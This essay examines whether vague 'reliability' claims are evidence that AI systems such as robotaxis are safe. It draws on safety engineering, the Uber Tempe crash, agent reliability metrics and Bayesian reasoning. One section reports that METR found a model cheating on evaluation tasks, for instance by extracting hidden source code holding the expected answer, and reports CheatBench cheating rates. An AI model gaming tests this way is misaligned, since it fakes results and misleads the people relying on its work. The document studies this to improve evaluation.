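# Can a vague claim of reliability be evidence that an AI system is safe?

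## What is the difference between a reliable system and a safe one?

Makers of safety-critical AI, especially driverless cars, often call a product "reliable" without saying what counts as a failure, how often each kind of failure occurs or whom it harms. Sometimes they add a figure such as 99.99%. It is hard to tell whether such a claim is evidence that the system is safe, largely because engineers use "reliable" and "safe" for two different properties.

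*Reliability* is the probability that a system performs its required function for a stated period under stated conditions. A *failure* is an occasion when the system does not perform that function. For example, a driverless shuttle bus might circle a university campus at low speed. Its *automated driving system* (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while active. The shuttle's required function is to follow its loop and to stop when, and only when, something is in the way. It can fail in at least two ways, by braking when the road is empty or by driving on when a person is in front of it. Engineers call each distinct way of failing a *failure mode*.

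The "stated conditions" need to be specified as carefully as the function. The *operational design domain* (ODD) is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the designers intend a system to work. For the shuttle, this might be the campus loop in daylight, below 20 km/h, without snow. The *operational profile* is how often each kind of situation arises in actual use. Two shuttles with the same ODD can have very different profiles if one passes a primary school at home time and the other passes a car park.

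The remaining terms concern harm. A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to harm in some circumstances. A shuttle rolling towards a pedestrian its sensors have missed is in a hazardous state, though the pedestrian may still step aside. *Severity* is how bad the harm is, from a bruise to a death, and *risk* combines severity with how often the harm occurs. *Safety*, a chapter of a Carnegie Mellon textbook on building software with machine learning, gives multiplying the two as the usual way to rank risks. *Safety* is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm, so a safe shuttle can still bruise someone very rarely. Someone has to decide what risk is unacceptable, and some vehicle standards set a number. A *safety case* is a document in which a maker presents a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The shuttle's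 might claim that it is acceptably safe on this loop in daylight, and support that with smaller claims, such as that it detects a child at fifteen metres, each with its test results.

### How the two come apart

One machine can be more reliable than another but less safe. Suppose shuttle A brakes needlessly once every 100 km on average but never fails to detect a person. Shuttle B never brakes needlessly, but fails to detect a person once every million kilometres on average. If failures arrive at a constant average rate of λ per kilometre, the chance of driving *d* kilometres without one is e^(−λd). Over a 100 km day, that is e^(−1), about 37%, for A, and e^(−0.0001), about 99.99%, for B. Suppose also that one in ten of B's detection failures injures somebody, while A's needless stops injure nobody because it travels so slowly. B then injures one person every ten million kilometres on average,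 and A injures none. B is therefore more reliable but less safe than A, though it might still be safe enough to run.

The classic statement of the distinction is by Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she rejects the assumption that accidents will not occur if nothing fails, and replaces it with "High reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety." By her definition, a component fails when it does not meet its specified requirements. If it meets them but the requirements themselves create a danger in the larger system, the component has not failed, and making it more reliable will only make it create that danger more consistently.

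Leveson's example is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that crashed on Mars. Its landing legs generated spurious signals when they unfolded during the descent, which was normal and expected. But the engineers had written the software to a specification in which such signals meant touchdown, so it shut down the descent engines while the craft was still in the air. The legs and the software both met their requirements, but the designers had not accounted for how the two would interact. Leveson calls this a component interaction accident, as opposed to a component failure accident, in which a part breaks.

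A system that never failed any item on a complete list of safety requirements would be safe, so one might object that a bad requirement only shows that someone should have written a better one. The objection also applies to Leveson's example of a whole system that is reliable and unsafe, a chemical plant that meets its production targets while leaking toxins. If the plant's required function included leaking nothing toxic, the plant would count as unreliable. But nobody has the complete list. Leveson argues that modern systems allow too many interactions between their parts for designers to plan for them all or find them all by testing. The problem of shuttles A and B also remains for any system that sometimes fails, because one probability covers failures that differ enormously in what they do to people.

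The reliability of an automated driving system (ADS) can depend on its context. Pedestrians, rain and low sun are part of its operating conditions, and moving it from one city to another can change how reliably it drives as well as how much harm it does. Leveson's *Safety-III*, a paper on applying safety engineering to healthcare, therefore overstates the point when it says that "Safety depends on context, while reliability does not". Its example is a gun, which fires just as reliably in a crowded shopping mall as in an empty desert. The claim works for a gun because bystanders don't affect whether it fires. Leveson's 2011 definition, which ties reliability to given conditions, fits driving better.

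The closest driving case to the Mars lander is a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, though it is less clear-cut. On 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's developmental ADS killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car was on its mapped test route, on a dry road, and within Uber's 45 mph limit, so the crash fell inside the ODD. The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, switched between the two, and settled on a bicycle, but never labelled her a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been, so it kept losing the evidence that she was moving across the road. Even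 if it had labelled her correctly, it assigned pedestrians an explicit goal, such as crossing, only when a crosswalk was nearby. It could still have predicted from her speed that she would cross if it had kept the label steady.

The braking design made things worse. When the ADS detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second because Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision after that, the ADS was designed to sound a warning and slow the car gradually, without braking hard to reduce the impact. The ADS reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

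The NTSB nevertheless named the human operator's inattention as the probable cause, because she was looking at her phone when her job was to take over. It also listed Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing safety risk among the contributing factors. The clean fault log is also weak evidence, since it shows only that the system detected no faults in itself. Still, no repair would have prevented this crash, because the behaviour that mattered came from design decisions and software limits. Vehicle standards call this kind of shortcoming a functional insufficiency.

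A system can also be unreliable but safe. If the campus shuttle pulls over and stops whenever its software's confidence is low, it may fail to complete its loop several times a day without hurting anyone. Engineers call a system *fail-safe* if its failures leave it in a harmless state. Leveson points out that human operators who ignore a prescribed procedure are unreliable by definition, but that doing so sometimes prevents an accident because the procedure was wrong for the circumstances.

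Improving either reliability or safety can worsen the other. Thicker walls make a pressure tank less likely to burst, but if it does burst, the pressure is higher and the explosion worse. The *Safety* chapter takes this example from Leveson and concludes that a thinner, less reliable tank with a relief valve may protect people better. Uber's one-second delay was a similar trade because it reduced false alarms but delayed braking, though needless hard braking also endangers drivers behind.

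### When working is what keeps people safe

Reliability is a large part of safety when a system must keep working to avoid harm, as a car's brakes must. The shuttle can safely stop operating because standing still at the kerb is harmless. A car at motorway speed has to keep steering and braking for some seconds before it reaches a safe state, and an aircraft may have to keep flying for hours. Jenihhin, Sonza Reorda and colleagues (2019), in *Challenges of Reliability Assessment and Enhancement in Autonomous Systems*, accept that a reliable system can be unsafe and a safe one unreliable. But they also note that the threat of severe failures often forces designers to make a system *fail-operational*, meaning that it keeps working, perhaps in a reduced way, after something breaks.

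The accident involving a Lufthansa Airbus A320 at Warsaw airport on 14 September 1993 illustrates both halves of the argument. The aircraft landed in heavy rain with a strong tailwind. According to Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), the aircraft's logic released two of its three means of stopping only when it registered the aircraft as on the ground. The ground spoilers, panels on the wings that destroy lift, needed either a load of at least 6,300 kg on each main landing-gear strut or a wheel speed above 72 knots on both sides. The thrust reversers needed both struts compressed. Such a lock makes sense because either device can cause a crash if it deploys in flight.

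The right gear touched down 770 metres past the threshold of a 2,800-metre runway, and the left gear touched down nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. Until then the spoilers and reversers stayed locked, as the written conditions required. The wheel brakes had a separate condition, based on wheel speed, and took effect about four seconds after the left gear touched down. The aircraft left the end of the runway at 72 knots and struck an embankment, killing one crew member and one passenger. The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw also described an approach speed well above the recommended one, worn tyres, a layer of water on the runway and a crew that did not abandon the landing.

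Leveson could fairly cite Warsaw as an accident in which the logic followed its specification. But above all, the people on board needed the aircraft to brake, and the danger was that it would not. If the required function is defined as "slows the aircraft when the crew calls for it", then the probability of performing it on a wet runway is very nearly a measure of safety.

Aviation treats reliability as a safety requirement. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, describe how engineers of flight-control systems write limits on failure rates into the safety requirements. One limit is that a given failure should not be expected to occur in the entire lifetime of all aircraft of one type. Another rule is that no single fault may cause a catastrophe. Both rules require reliability for the sake of safety, and both apply to particular failures.

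The same authors, who have spent decades on the assurance of critical software, write that in modern aircraft, where those demands are met, no accident has come from a failure to verify that the system met its safety requirements. They trace every accident to the requirements themselves, because nobody identified a hazard or because the requirements rested on a wrong picture of the environment. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as an egregious example, where the requirements did not deal with the likelihood and hazards of a fault in a single sensor. A component did fail in those crashes, unlike in the Mars lander case. The authors base their claim on experience and present no accident data, but if it is even roughly right, it strongly supports Leveson. It can also be read in a way that is less favourable to her. Bad requirements may dominate the aviation record because the industry has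 already spent a great deal of time and money on making equipment that does what the requirements say. In an industry that had not done this, ordinary failures could still be killing people.

Leveson partly agrees, counting air traffic control and healthcare as systems in which safety is part of the mission. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) says much the same of firefighting and of aircraft carriers in peacetime, when the main goal is to get aircraft up and down safely and a risky flight can wait. In wartime the carrier has other goals as well, so its mission overlaps less with safety. A driverless taxi is closer to the wartime carrier because its business is to deliver passengers promptly, and a company could improve its record of completed trips by making the car less likely to stop.

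### Components with no complete specification

The argument so far assumes that a specification exists. We can find out whether the Warsaw spoilers malfunctioned by checking their behaviour against the specified 6,300 kg. A pedestrian detector trained on labelled images has no equivalent specification. Developers train such a detector because nobody can write down the rule that separates images containing a pedestrian from images that do not. The *Safety* chapter describes learned models as lacking meaningful functional specifications, and warns that developers may be unable to say what a correct output would be.

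The Tempe crash shows how this makes the word "failure" ambiguous. A human labeller could label a person walking beside a bicycle as either a pedestrian or a bicycle, and the choice should hardly have mattered for avoiding her. One engineer could say that the detector failed several times in five seconds, another that it made reasonable guesses which the rest of the software handled badly. Even with ordinary electronics, as Jenihhin and colleagues point out, it is partly a matter of judgement whether the consequence of a fault counts as a failure and how serious it is, and engineers have room to argue for the milder classification. They have much more room with a learned component. In practice, the "reliability" of such a component tends to mean its average accuracy on a set of test images, which is different from the probability that it will meet a requirement.

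Machine learning also undermines verification, the step that aviation does well. Engineers verify a conventional system by relying on their understanding of how it works in every circumstance, and Bloomfield and Rushby judge that this is seldom feasible for learned behaviour. Makers of driverless cars therefore face aviation's hard problem of getting the requirements right, but lack its solution to the easier problem of checking that the system meets them.

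The vehicle as a whole can still have clear requirements, such as "do not drive into people", but we lack a way to translate them into a test that each output of the detector passes or fails. Bloomfield and Rushby and the *Safety* chapter give much the same advice, which is to assume that the learned component will sometimes be wrong and to add something simpler and better understood to catch the dangerous errors. The Volvo that Uber converted came with safeguards of this kind, a collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Uber had switched both off while its ADS was driving, and the NTSB found that this removed a layer of protection without fully replacing it. Uber made them available again after the crash.

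## What does a vague reliability claim leave out?

Suppose a company announces that its robotaxi is "99.99% reliable". Nobody could test this claim as it stands. Two people could watch the same car for a month, count honestly, and still disagree about whether it had met the figure.

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a reliability claim is valid only if it comes with a definition of failure, a specified operating envelope (roughly the ODD, plus assumptions about users, inputs and attacks) and documented evidence. For the robotaxi, this means that the company has to answer seven questions:

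- What counts as a failure? A crash does, but the company might or might not count a needless stop, a call to a remote operator, or a red light run at an empty junction.
- What is the unit? The car could succeed in 99.99% of its decisions, miles, hours or trips.
- What were the conditions? A month of dry suburban afternoons is a much easier test than a month of city nights, so the company needs to give both the ODD and the operational profile.
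- How severe are the failures? The remaining 0.01% could be late arrivals or collisions.
- Which version of the software does the figure describe?
- How much statistical confidence does the record support?
- Who counted, and can anyone else check the count?

Failure is hard to define. Pan and colleagues want the definition to include unacceptable ways of reaching a good result, so the red light would presumably count as a failure even though the passenger arrived unharmed. They also want to count it as a success when a generative AI system notices that its reasoning is unsupported and hands over to a human. If the same rule applied to driving, every cautious pull-over would be a success. That seems fine for a slow campus shuttle, but a robotaxi that stops in a live traffic lane to wait for help can endanger people, and it hasn't got its passenger home. The company could change its reliability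 figure a lot just by reclassifying these stops.

The software version matters because robotaxi companies update their software. Pan and colleagues hold that the evidence must come from the exact configuration in use, and that engineers must document every change and retest whatever it affects. If ten million miles are spread over twenty versions, the version now on the road might have driven very few of them. Discarding all the older miles would be too strict, since an update to the passenger app probably doesn't change how the car brakes. But when engineers retrain a learned component, it is hard to know which of its behaviours have changed.

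A reliability percentage alone leaves out statistical confidence. One failure in 10,000 trips and 100 failures in a million trips both give 99.99%. For the smaller record, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about one failure in 1,800 trips to one in 395,000. For the larger, it runs from about one in 8,200 to one in 12,300. Both intervals assume that failures occur independently. Pan and colleagues warn that field records can vary more than this assumption allows, as they would if one set of roadworks confused a whole fleet in the same week. The interval should then be wider.

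### How much the unit matters

Suppose the robotaxi's trips last 20 minutes and its software makes ten driving decisions a second. If one trip in 10,000 fails, the car averages one failure per 3,300 hours or so of driving. If one decision in 10,000 fails, it averages 3.6 failures an hour, because it makes 36,000 decisions in that time. The per-decision reading allows 12,000 times as many failures as the per-trip reading, because each trip contains 12,000 decisions. The table adds two other readings, and the one in miles assumes an average speed of 20 mph.

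| 99.99% of what? | Average driving time per failure |
|---|---|
| Decisions | 17 minutes |
| Miles | 500 hours |
| Trips | about 3,300 hours |
| Hours | 10,000 hours |

A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would have three failures a day if the failure rate is per trip and 36,000 if it is per decision.

A company could quote a per-decision figure in good faith, since engineers who test a pedestrian detector naturally count images, but a reader may mistake it for a per-trip figure. If a single wrong decision ruined a trip, and if decisions failed independently, the chance of a good trip would be 0.9999^12,000, or about 30%. In real driving, a single error usually matters less than this calculation assumes, because a detector that misses a pedestrian for a tenth of a second usually finds her in the next image. But errors also tend to come in runs, which makes them more dangerous.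 In the Tempe crash, Uber's software kept relabelling the same woman for several seconds. Converting a per-decision figure into a per-trip figure therefore requires knowing how the errors cluster and how many in a row it takes to cause harm.

A bare count of failures is even less useful, because "four failures last year" could describe an excellent fleet or a terrible one, depending on how far it drove. Pan and colleagues make this point about AI incident reports in general, which rarely record exposure, meaning the miles, task-hours or tool calls during which something could have gone wrong. Companies that publish their crashes per million miles at least state the unit of exposure.

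### Averages and rare cases

Even when the unit is clear, an average can hide the one failure that people care about. If 50 people in a group of 1,000 are ill, a diagnostic model that labels everyone healthy is 95% accurate but misses every patient. A second model catches 45 of the 50 patients but wrongly flags 100 healthy people as ill. It is right about 895 people, so it is only 89.5% accurate, yet almost any doctor would prefer it.

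A diagnostic system can be highly accurate and still miss many ill people, because accuracy gives the same weight to a missed illness (a false negative) and a false alarm (a false positive), and healthy people greatly outnumber ill ones. *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems* (Mishra, Rao and colleagues, 2024) argues that each field has to define what counts as an AI failure. A lender might reasonably regard a bad loan and a lost customer as comparable errors, but a radiologist can't treat a missed tumour and an unnecessary second scan that way.

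Driving has the same imbalance in an extreme form, since the road ahead is clear nearly all the time. Suppose somebody is in the robotaxi's path for one second in every 10,000 seconds of driving (a little under three hours). Software that never brakes for anyone would then make the right braking decision 99.99% of the time.

Averages over different kinds of work cause a similar problem. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's AI agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a human two to four hours, up from 23% in March. (An *AI agent* is a system, usually built on a language model, that carries out multi-step tasks by using software tools.) In a separate breakdown by kind of task, the agents succeeded at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs, 35% of launching them, and 25% of writing the code that serves finished models to users. A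 manager who knew only that the agents succeeded "nearly half" the time would expect too much of them in writing that code. OpenAI published the breakdown next to the average, and the robotaxi company would need to do the same for night driving, rain and pedestrians.

### Splitting reliability into parts

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University try to replace the single success rate with twelve metrics, grouped into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding facts on the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, where the agent can issue refunds and change bookings.

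To measure consistency, the researchers ran every task five times and checked whether the agent behaved the same way each time. For robustness, they reworded the instructions in five ways, gave the agent's tools a 20% chance of failing, and changed the format of the data. For predictability, they asked the agent how confident it was and compared its stated confidence with the result. For safety, they had a language model check the transcripts for violations, such as changing a booking without permission, and grade how serious each one was.

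Their measure of consistent outcomes shows why a single success rate isn't enough. If an agent succeeds at a task in a fraction *p* of its runs, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)², and its overall consistency is the average over all tasks. Suppose one agent always succeeds at the same 60% of tasks and always fails at the rest, while another succeeds in three runs out of five on every task. Both have a success rate of 60%, but the first agent's consistency is 1 and the second's is 0.04. We could keep the first agent away from the tasks it fails, just as a robotaxi company could route its cars around the one junction they can't handle, but we can't do this with the second agent because it can fail at any task.

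An agent that fails every task every time also scores a perfect 1 under this formula. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately made their metrics independent of how often the agent succeeds, so their "reliability" doesn't measure the probability that the agent will perform a required function. Anyone who needs that probability still has to check the success rate.

Over 24 months of model releases, the overall reliability score improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely any on GAIA. All the models had low outcome consistency, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled broken tools well, but some did noticeably worse when the researchers reworded the request. Recent models' stated confidence matched their success rates better than older models' did. On GAIA, though, it was no better a guide to which answers were wrong, and for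 a few models it was a worse one.

An agent that always succeeds is automatically consistent, so one could object that none of this will matter once agents are good enough. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect agents but reply that current ones are far from perfect on realistic tasks. I think they are right, though, as they acknowledge, two sets of tasks are a narrow base for a claim about agents in general. They also tested each set with only one software framework around the models.

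Their safety score, which accounts for severity, is 1 minus the product of the probability that the agent breaks a rule in a task and the average severity when it does. Low, medium and high severity are weighted 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and only the worst violation in each task counts. This follows the usual definition of risk as frequency times severity, so frequent minor violations can score the same as rare serious ones. An agent that commits a low-severity violation in 40% of tasks scores 1 − 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.9, as does one that commits a high-severity violation in 10% of tasks. These weights would be a poor fit for driving, because a death would count as only four times as bad as a scraped bumper.

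Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging it in would make an agent look good even if it behaved well 99% of the time and did something catastrophic in the other 1%. They report the frequency and severity of violations both separately and combined. On τ-bench, recent models broke rules much less often than older ones, and severe violations were rare. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

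### When the scoring rule decides the result

A test of a single model shows how much a result can depend on what counts as failure. In June 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

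METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave the model a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). When METR discarded the attempts that involved cheating, the estimate rose to 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours), but several of the most informative long tasks had no data left. When METR counted cheating as success, the estimate passed 270 hours, far outside the range in which it trusts its tasks. The estimates differed more than twentyfold depending on the scoring rule, although the model's recorded behaviour was the same.

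The right way to count cheating depends on what one wants to know. Someone who wants to hand work to the model should count it as failure, because a faked result is no use to them. Someone who worries about what the model could do might find 11.3 hours too low, since a model that took a shortcut may also have been able to do the task properly. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

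Other models cheat too, although METR had detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* describes CheatBench, a test by the non-profit Center for AI Safety. The probability of cheating on it ranged from 11% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for xAI's Grok. A scoring rule that ignored cheating would therefore favour some companies' models over others.

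Time horizons also depend on the test conditions. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks and new testing software in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR also bases the length of a task on the times of people who completed it, which leaves out those who tried and failed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that including the failed attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%, but that the time horizons take to double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Imperfect figures can therefore still be useful. If a robotaxi company counted failures in a questionable way but never changed its method, its figures could still show whether the cars were improving, even if they didn't show how good the cars were.

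METR has since added tasks whose answers no program can check. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the update in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. For work like this, "failure" means that a qualified person was not satisfied, so a reader needs to know who judged the work and what they were looking for.

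Who runs the evaluation matters for ordinary tests as well. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR writes that it changed no conclusions as a result, and that both sides understood the review to be about confidential information. But it points out that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that rested on non-public information, and it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Publishing the method helps because outsiders can then find mistakes. Four readers of an early version of the Princeton paper found an error in how it calculated outcome consistency, and Rabanser and colleagues corrected it.

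## Does a vague claim make safety any more probable?

Nobody can test the claim that a robotaxi is "99.99% reliable" until the company defines its terms. The claim could still be a sign that the car is safe, just as a full car park is a sign that a restaurant is good. The argument that it is hardly a sign at all has four premises:

1. Whether a system is safe depends on how often it causes harm and how severe the harm is.
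2. A vague reliability claim can be true of a system that causes tolerable harm and also of one that causes intolerable harm.
3. An observation supports a hypothesis only so far as it is more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.
4. Makers of safe systems and makers of unsafe ones are about equally likely to make the claim.

If all four hold, hearing the claim should barely change anyone's opinion of whether the system is safe.

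The first premise follows from the definition of safety as freedom from unacceptable risk. The second holds because the unspecified failures could be late arrivals or collisions, but it shows only that the robotaxi claim doesn't prove safety. A claim that could be true of a dangerous car can still be evidence that a car is safe, since nearly all evidence is compatible with the hypothesis being false. *Likelihoodism and Guidance for Belief*, a philosophy paper, describes a tuberculosis test that is "99% reliable", meaning that it detects the disease in 99% of the people who have it and wrongly reports it in 1% of those who don't. A healthy person can test positive, yet a positive result is strong evidence of tuberculosis because it is 99 times as probable in somebody who is ill. To show that the robotaxi claim is weak evidence, we need to know how much more often makers of safe cars make it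 than makers of unsafe ones.

The third premise is close to what philosophers call the law of likelihood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood* states that evidence supports one hypothesis over a rival if and only if the evidence is more probable under the first than under the second, and that the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strong the support is. Neither probability matters on its own. Almost every maker of a safe car would call it reliable, but if almost every maker of an unsafe car would too, the robotaxi company's claim barely supports the hypothesis that its car is safe.

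Safety engineers use the same idea. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) ask for evidence that discriminates between a claim and its negation. In their example, a team wants to show that its test oracle, which decides whether the outcome of a test is correct, is sound. The team points out that the oracle performed well on the previous version of the system. But if the requirements have changed a little since then, this record shows nothing about the changed ones, and without further information Bloomfield and Rushby put its value at zero. The record is true, but the team could have produced it even with an unsound oracle.

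Some statisticians reject the law, including the classical school of R. A. Fisher, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who prefer to ask how often a procedure would lead to the wrong answer. *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014), a post on a blog about the philosophy of statistics, also argues against it as an account of evidence. The dispute makes little difference here. Suppose we ask makers whether their systems are reliable and accept as safe every system whose maker says yes. If most makers of unsafe systems say yes, we will wrongly accept most unsafe systems.

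### A worked example

Bayes' rule shows how far the claim should move us. All the inputs here are invented. Suppose that 20% of the driverless cars on offer are safe, that 95% of the makers of safe cars call them reliable, and that 85% of the makers of unsafe cars do the same. Then

P(safe | claim) = (0.95 × 0.20) / (0.95 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.80) = 0.19 / 0.87 ≈ 22%.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 cars are safe. If 190 of the safe cars and 680 of the 800 unsafe ones are called reliable, then 190 of the 870 "reliable" cars are safe. Hearing the claim raises the probability that a car is safe from 20% to about 22%.

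Now suppose the company defines its failures, states how often each kind occurs, and has an outside auditor check the figures. If 80% of the makers of safe cars could make such a claim and pass the audit, but only 8% of the makers of unsafe cars could, that would leave 160 safe cars and 64 unsafe ones, and the probability of safety would rise to 71%.

| | Vague claim | Audited, defined claim |
|---|---|---|
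| Safe makers who can make it | 95% | 80% |
| Unsafe makers who can make it | 85% | 8% |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.12 | 10 |
| Kemeny–Oppenheim measure | 0.06 | 0.82 |
| Probability of safety, starting from 20% | 22% | 71% |

Bloomfield and Rushby describe the Kemeny–Oppenheim measure as a popular way to weigh evidence. It divides the difference between the two percentages by their sum, giving 0 for worthless evidence and 1 for evidence that only a safe maker could produce. The audited claim is far better evidence than the vague one, even though fewer safe makers can make it, because so few unsafe makers can.

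About 21 weak claims, each contributing a factor of 1.12, would together give a factor of 10, but only if the claims were independent. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains that a second piece of evidence adds more weight the more surprising or different it is, given the first. If a company has already called its car reliable in a press release, the same claim in an advertisement is unsurprising and adds little weight.

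The same paper warns that confidence can be high after a piece of evidence simply because it was high before. A reader who was 90% sure the robotaxi was safe before the vague claim would be 91% sure after it, and might wrongly credit the claim for the whole 91%.

With these inputs, a company's silence would change the probability of safety more than its claim does. Only 5% of makers of safe cars and 15% of makers of unsafe ones don't call their cars reliable, so silence would lower the probability from 20% to about 8%. A missing audit can also be evidence. Suppose that audits are cheap and customary, and that every maker who could pass one gets one. Suppose also that makers of safe cars are equally likely to pass whether or not they make the vague claim, and that the same is true of makers of unsafe cars. A company that offers only the vague claim would then have about a 6% chance of having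 a safe car. In an industry where few companies can get or afford an audit, not having one is very weak evidence that a company's car is unsafe.

The 8% depends heavily on the auditor. If a weak audit let through 40% of unsafe cars, passing it would raise the probability of safety only to 33%. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) therefore proposes a standard scale of "AI Assurance Levels", which would show how confident a sceptical outsider can be in an auditor's findings, given the auditor's access, evidence and methods. It also warns against treating an evaluation of one component as an evaluation of the whole system. For example, an auditor could confirm every figure about a pedestrian detector without learning whether the car brakes in time.

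### What if nobody knows the inputs?

To get the 20% starting figure, we have to choose which companies to count. We could count every company that has tested driverless cars, only those that carry paying passengers, or only those that use a similar set of sensors, and each group would probably give a different figure. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and it has no general solution. It affects the starting probability more than it affects the comparison between the two claims, because the vague claim multiplies the odds of safety by 1.12 and the audited claim multiplies them by 10, whatever figure a reader starts from.

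The likelihood ratio also poses a problem, because "unsafe" covers many different cars. Likelihoodists, who want statisticians to report only objective likelihoods, hold that a hypothesis combining several specific ones doesn't give the evidence a well-defined probability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the probability depends on how much weight one gives each specific hypothesis, and likelihoodists consider that choice too subjective.

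The mixture of unsafe cars also matters in practice. Suppose that half of the 800 unsafe cars fail often and obviously, while the other half drive smoothly but very occasionally kill somebody. Makers of the obviously bad cars might make the vague claim 75% of the time, and makers of the cars that rarely fail 95% of the time, averaging the 85% in the example. The claim helps rule out the obviously bad cars, whose share falls from 40% to 34%. But it doesn't help distinguish the safe cars from those that occasionally kill. It raises the probability that the car is safe from 20% to 22%, and the probability that it drives smoothly but occasionally kills from 40% to 44%.

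Ranges are another way to handle unknown inputs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes a theory in which a person's belief is a set of probabilities, like a committee whose members each hold a definite opinion that fits the evidence. Suppose the members' starting probabilities of safety run from 5% to 50%. They estimate that 90% to 100% of safe makers would make the vague claim, and 70% to 100% of unsafe ones. After hearing the claim, their probabilities run from 4.5% to 59%. The range has widened, which the entry calls dilation, because some members suspect that makers of unsafe cars are more likely to make the claim. For the audited claim, suppose the estimates are 70% to 90% for safe makers and 4% to 15% for unsafe ones. The members' probabilities then run from 20% to 96%. They still disagree widely, but the most sceptical member now thinks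 safety about four times as probable as before.

A critic can also claim too much ignorance. If the starting range of probabilities runs from 0 to 100%, Bayes' rule leaves it there whatever the evidence, as long as the evidence is possible on both hypotheses. So a critic who dismisses the vague claim because we know nothing about the car would have to dismiss the audited claim too.

Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against putting numbers on these probabilities. They recommend rough judgements such as "low" or "high", and think the main benefit comes from asking how well the evidence would fit the opposite conclusion. A rough judgement is enough for the vague claim, which would be persuasive only if safe makers were much more likely than unsafe ones to make it. If the probability of safety starts at 20%, the claim raises it to 50% only if fewer than about one in four unsafe makers would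 call their cars reliable.

### Does reliability go with careful engineering?

A defender of vague claims could object that safe makers are clearly more likely than unsafe ones to claim reliability. A company that reviews its code, investigates every odd reading and tests thoroughly will probably have fewer needless stops and also fewer missed pedestrians. Reliability would then be a sign of safety even if nobody listed the failure modes.

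Evidence from AI agents suggests that some parts of reliability improve along with safety. Rabanser and colleagues found that larger models were generally safer and more robust than smaller ones, and that their stated confidence generally matched their results better, although they were often no more consistent. However, model size is only a rough proxy for careful engineering.

The objection is probably right about reliability, but the public hears only a claim of reliability. Suppose that 80% of safe cars and 30% of unsafe ones are reliable. Verifying that a car was reliable would then double the probability that it was safe, from 20% to 40%. But suppose also that 98% of makers of reliable cars call them reliable, and that 85% of makers of unreliable cars do too. Then about 95% of makers of safe cars and 89% of makers of unsafe ones make the claim, and hearing it raises the probability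 of safety only from 20% to 21%. Most of the information is lost because most makers of unreliable cars also call them reliable.

Companies can often make an unreliable AI system sound reliable without lying, because they choose the measure. Suppose an AI agent succeeds in 60% of its independent attempts at a task. The chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99%, while the chance that all five succeed is 0.6⁵, or 8%. A company selling this agent could truthfully advertise the 99% figure. Researchers use both measures, and Rabanser and colleagues point to the gap between them as a sign that capable agents can still be unreliable.

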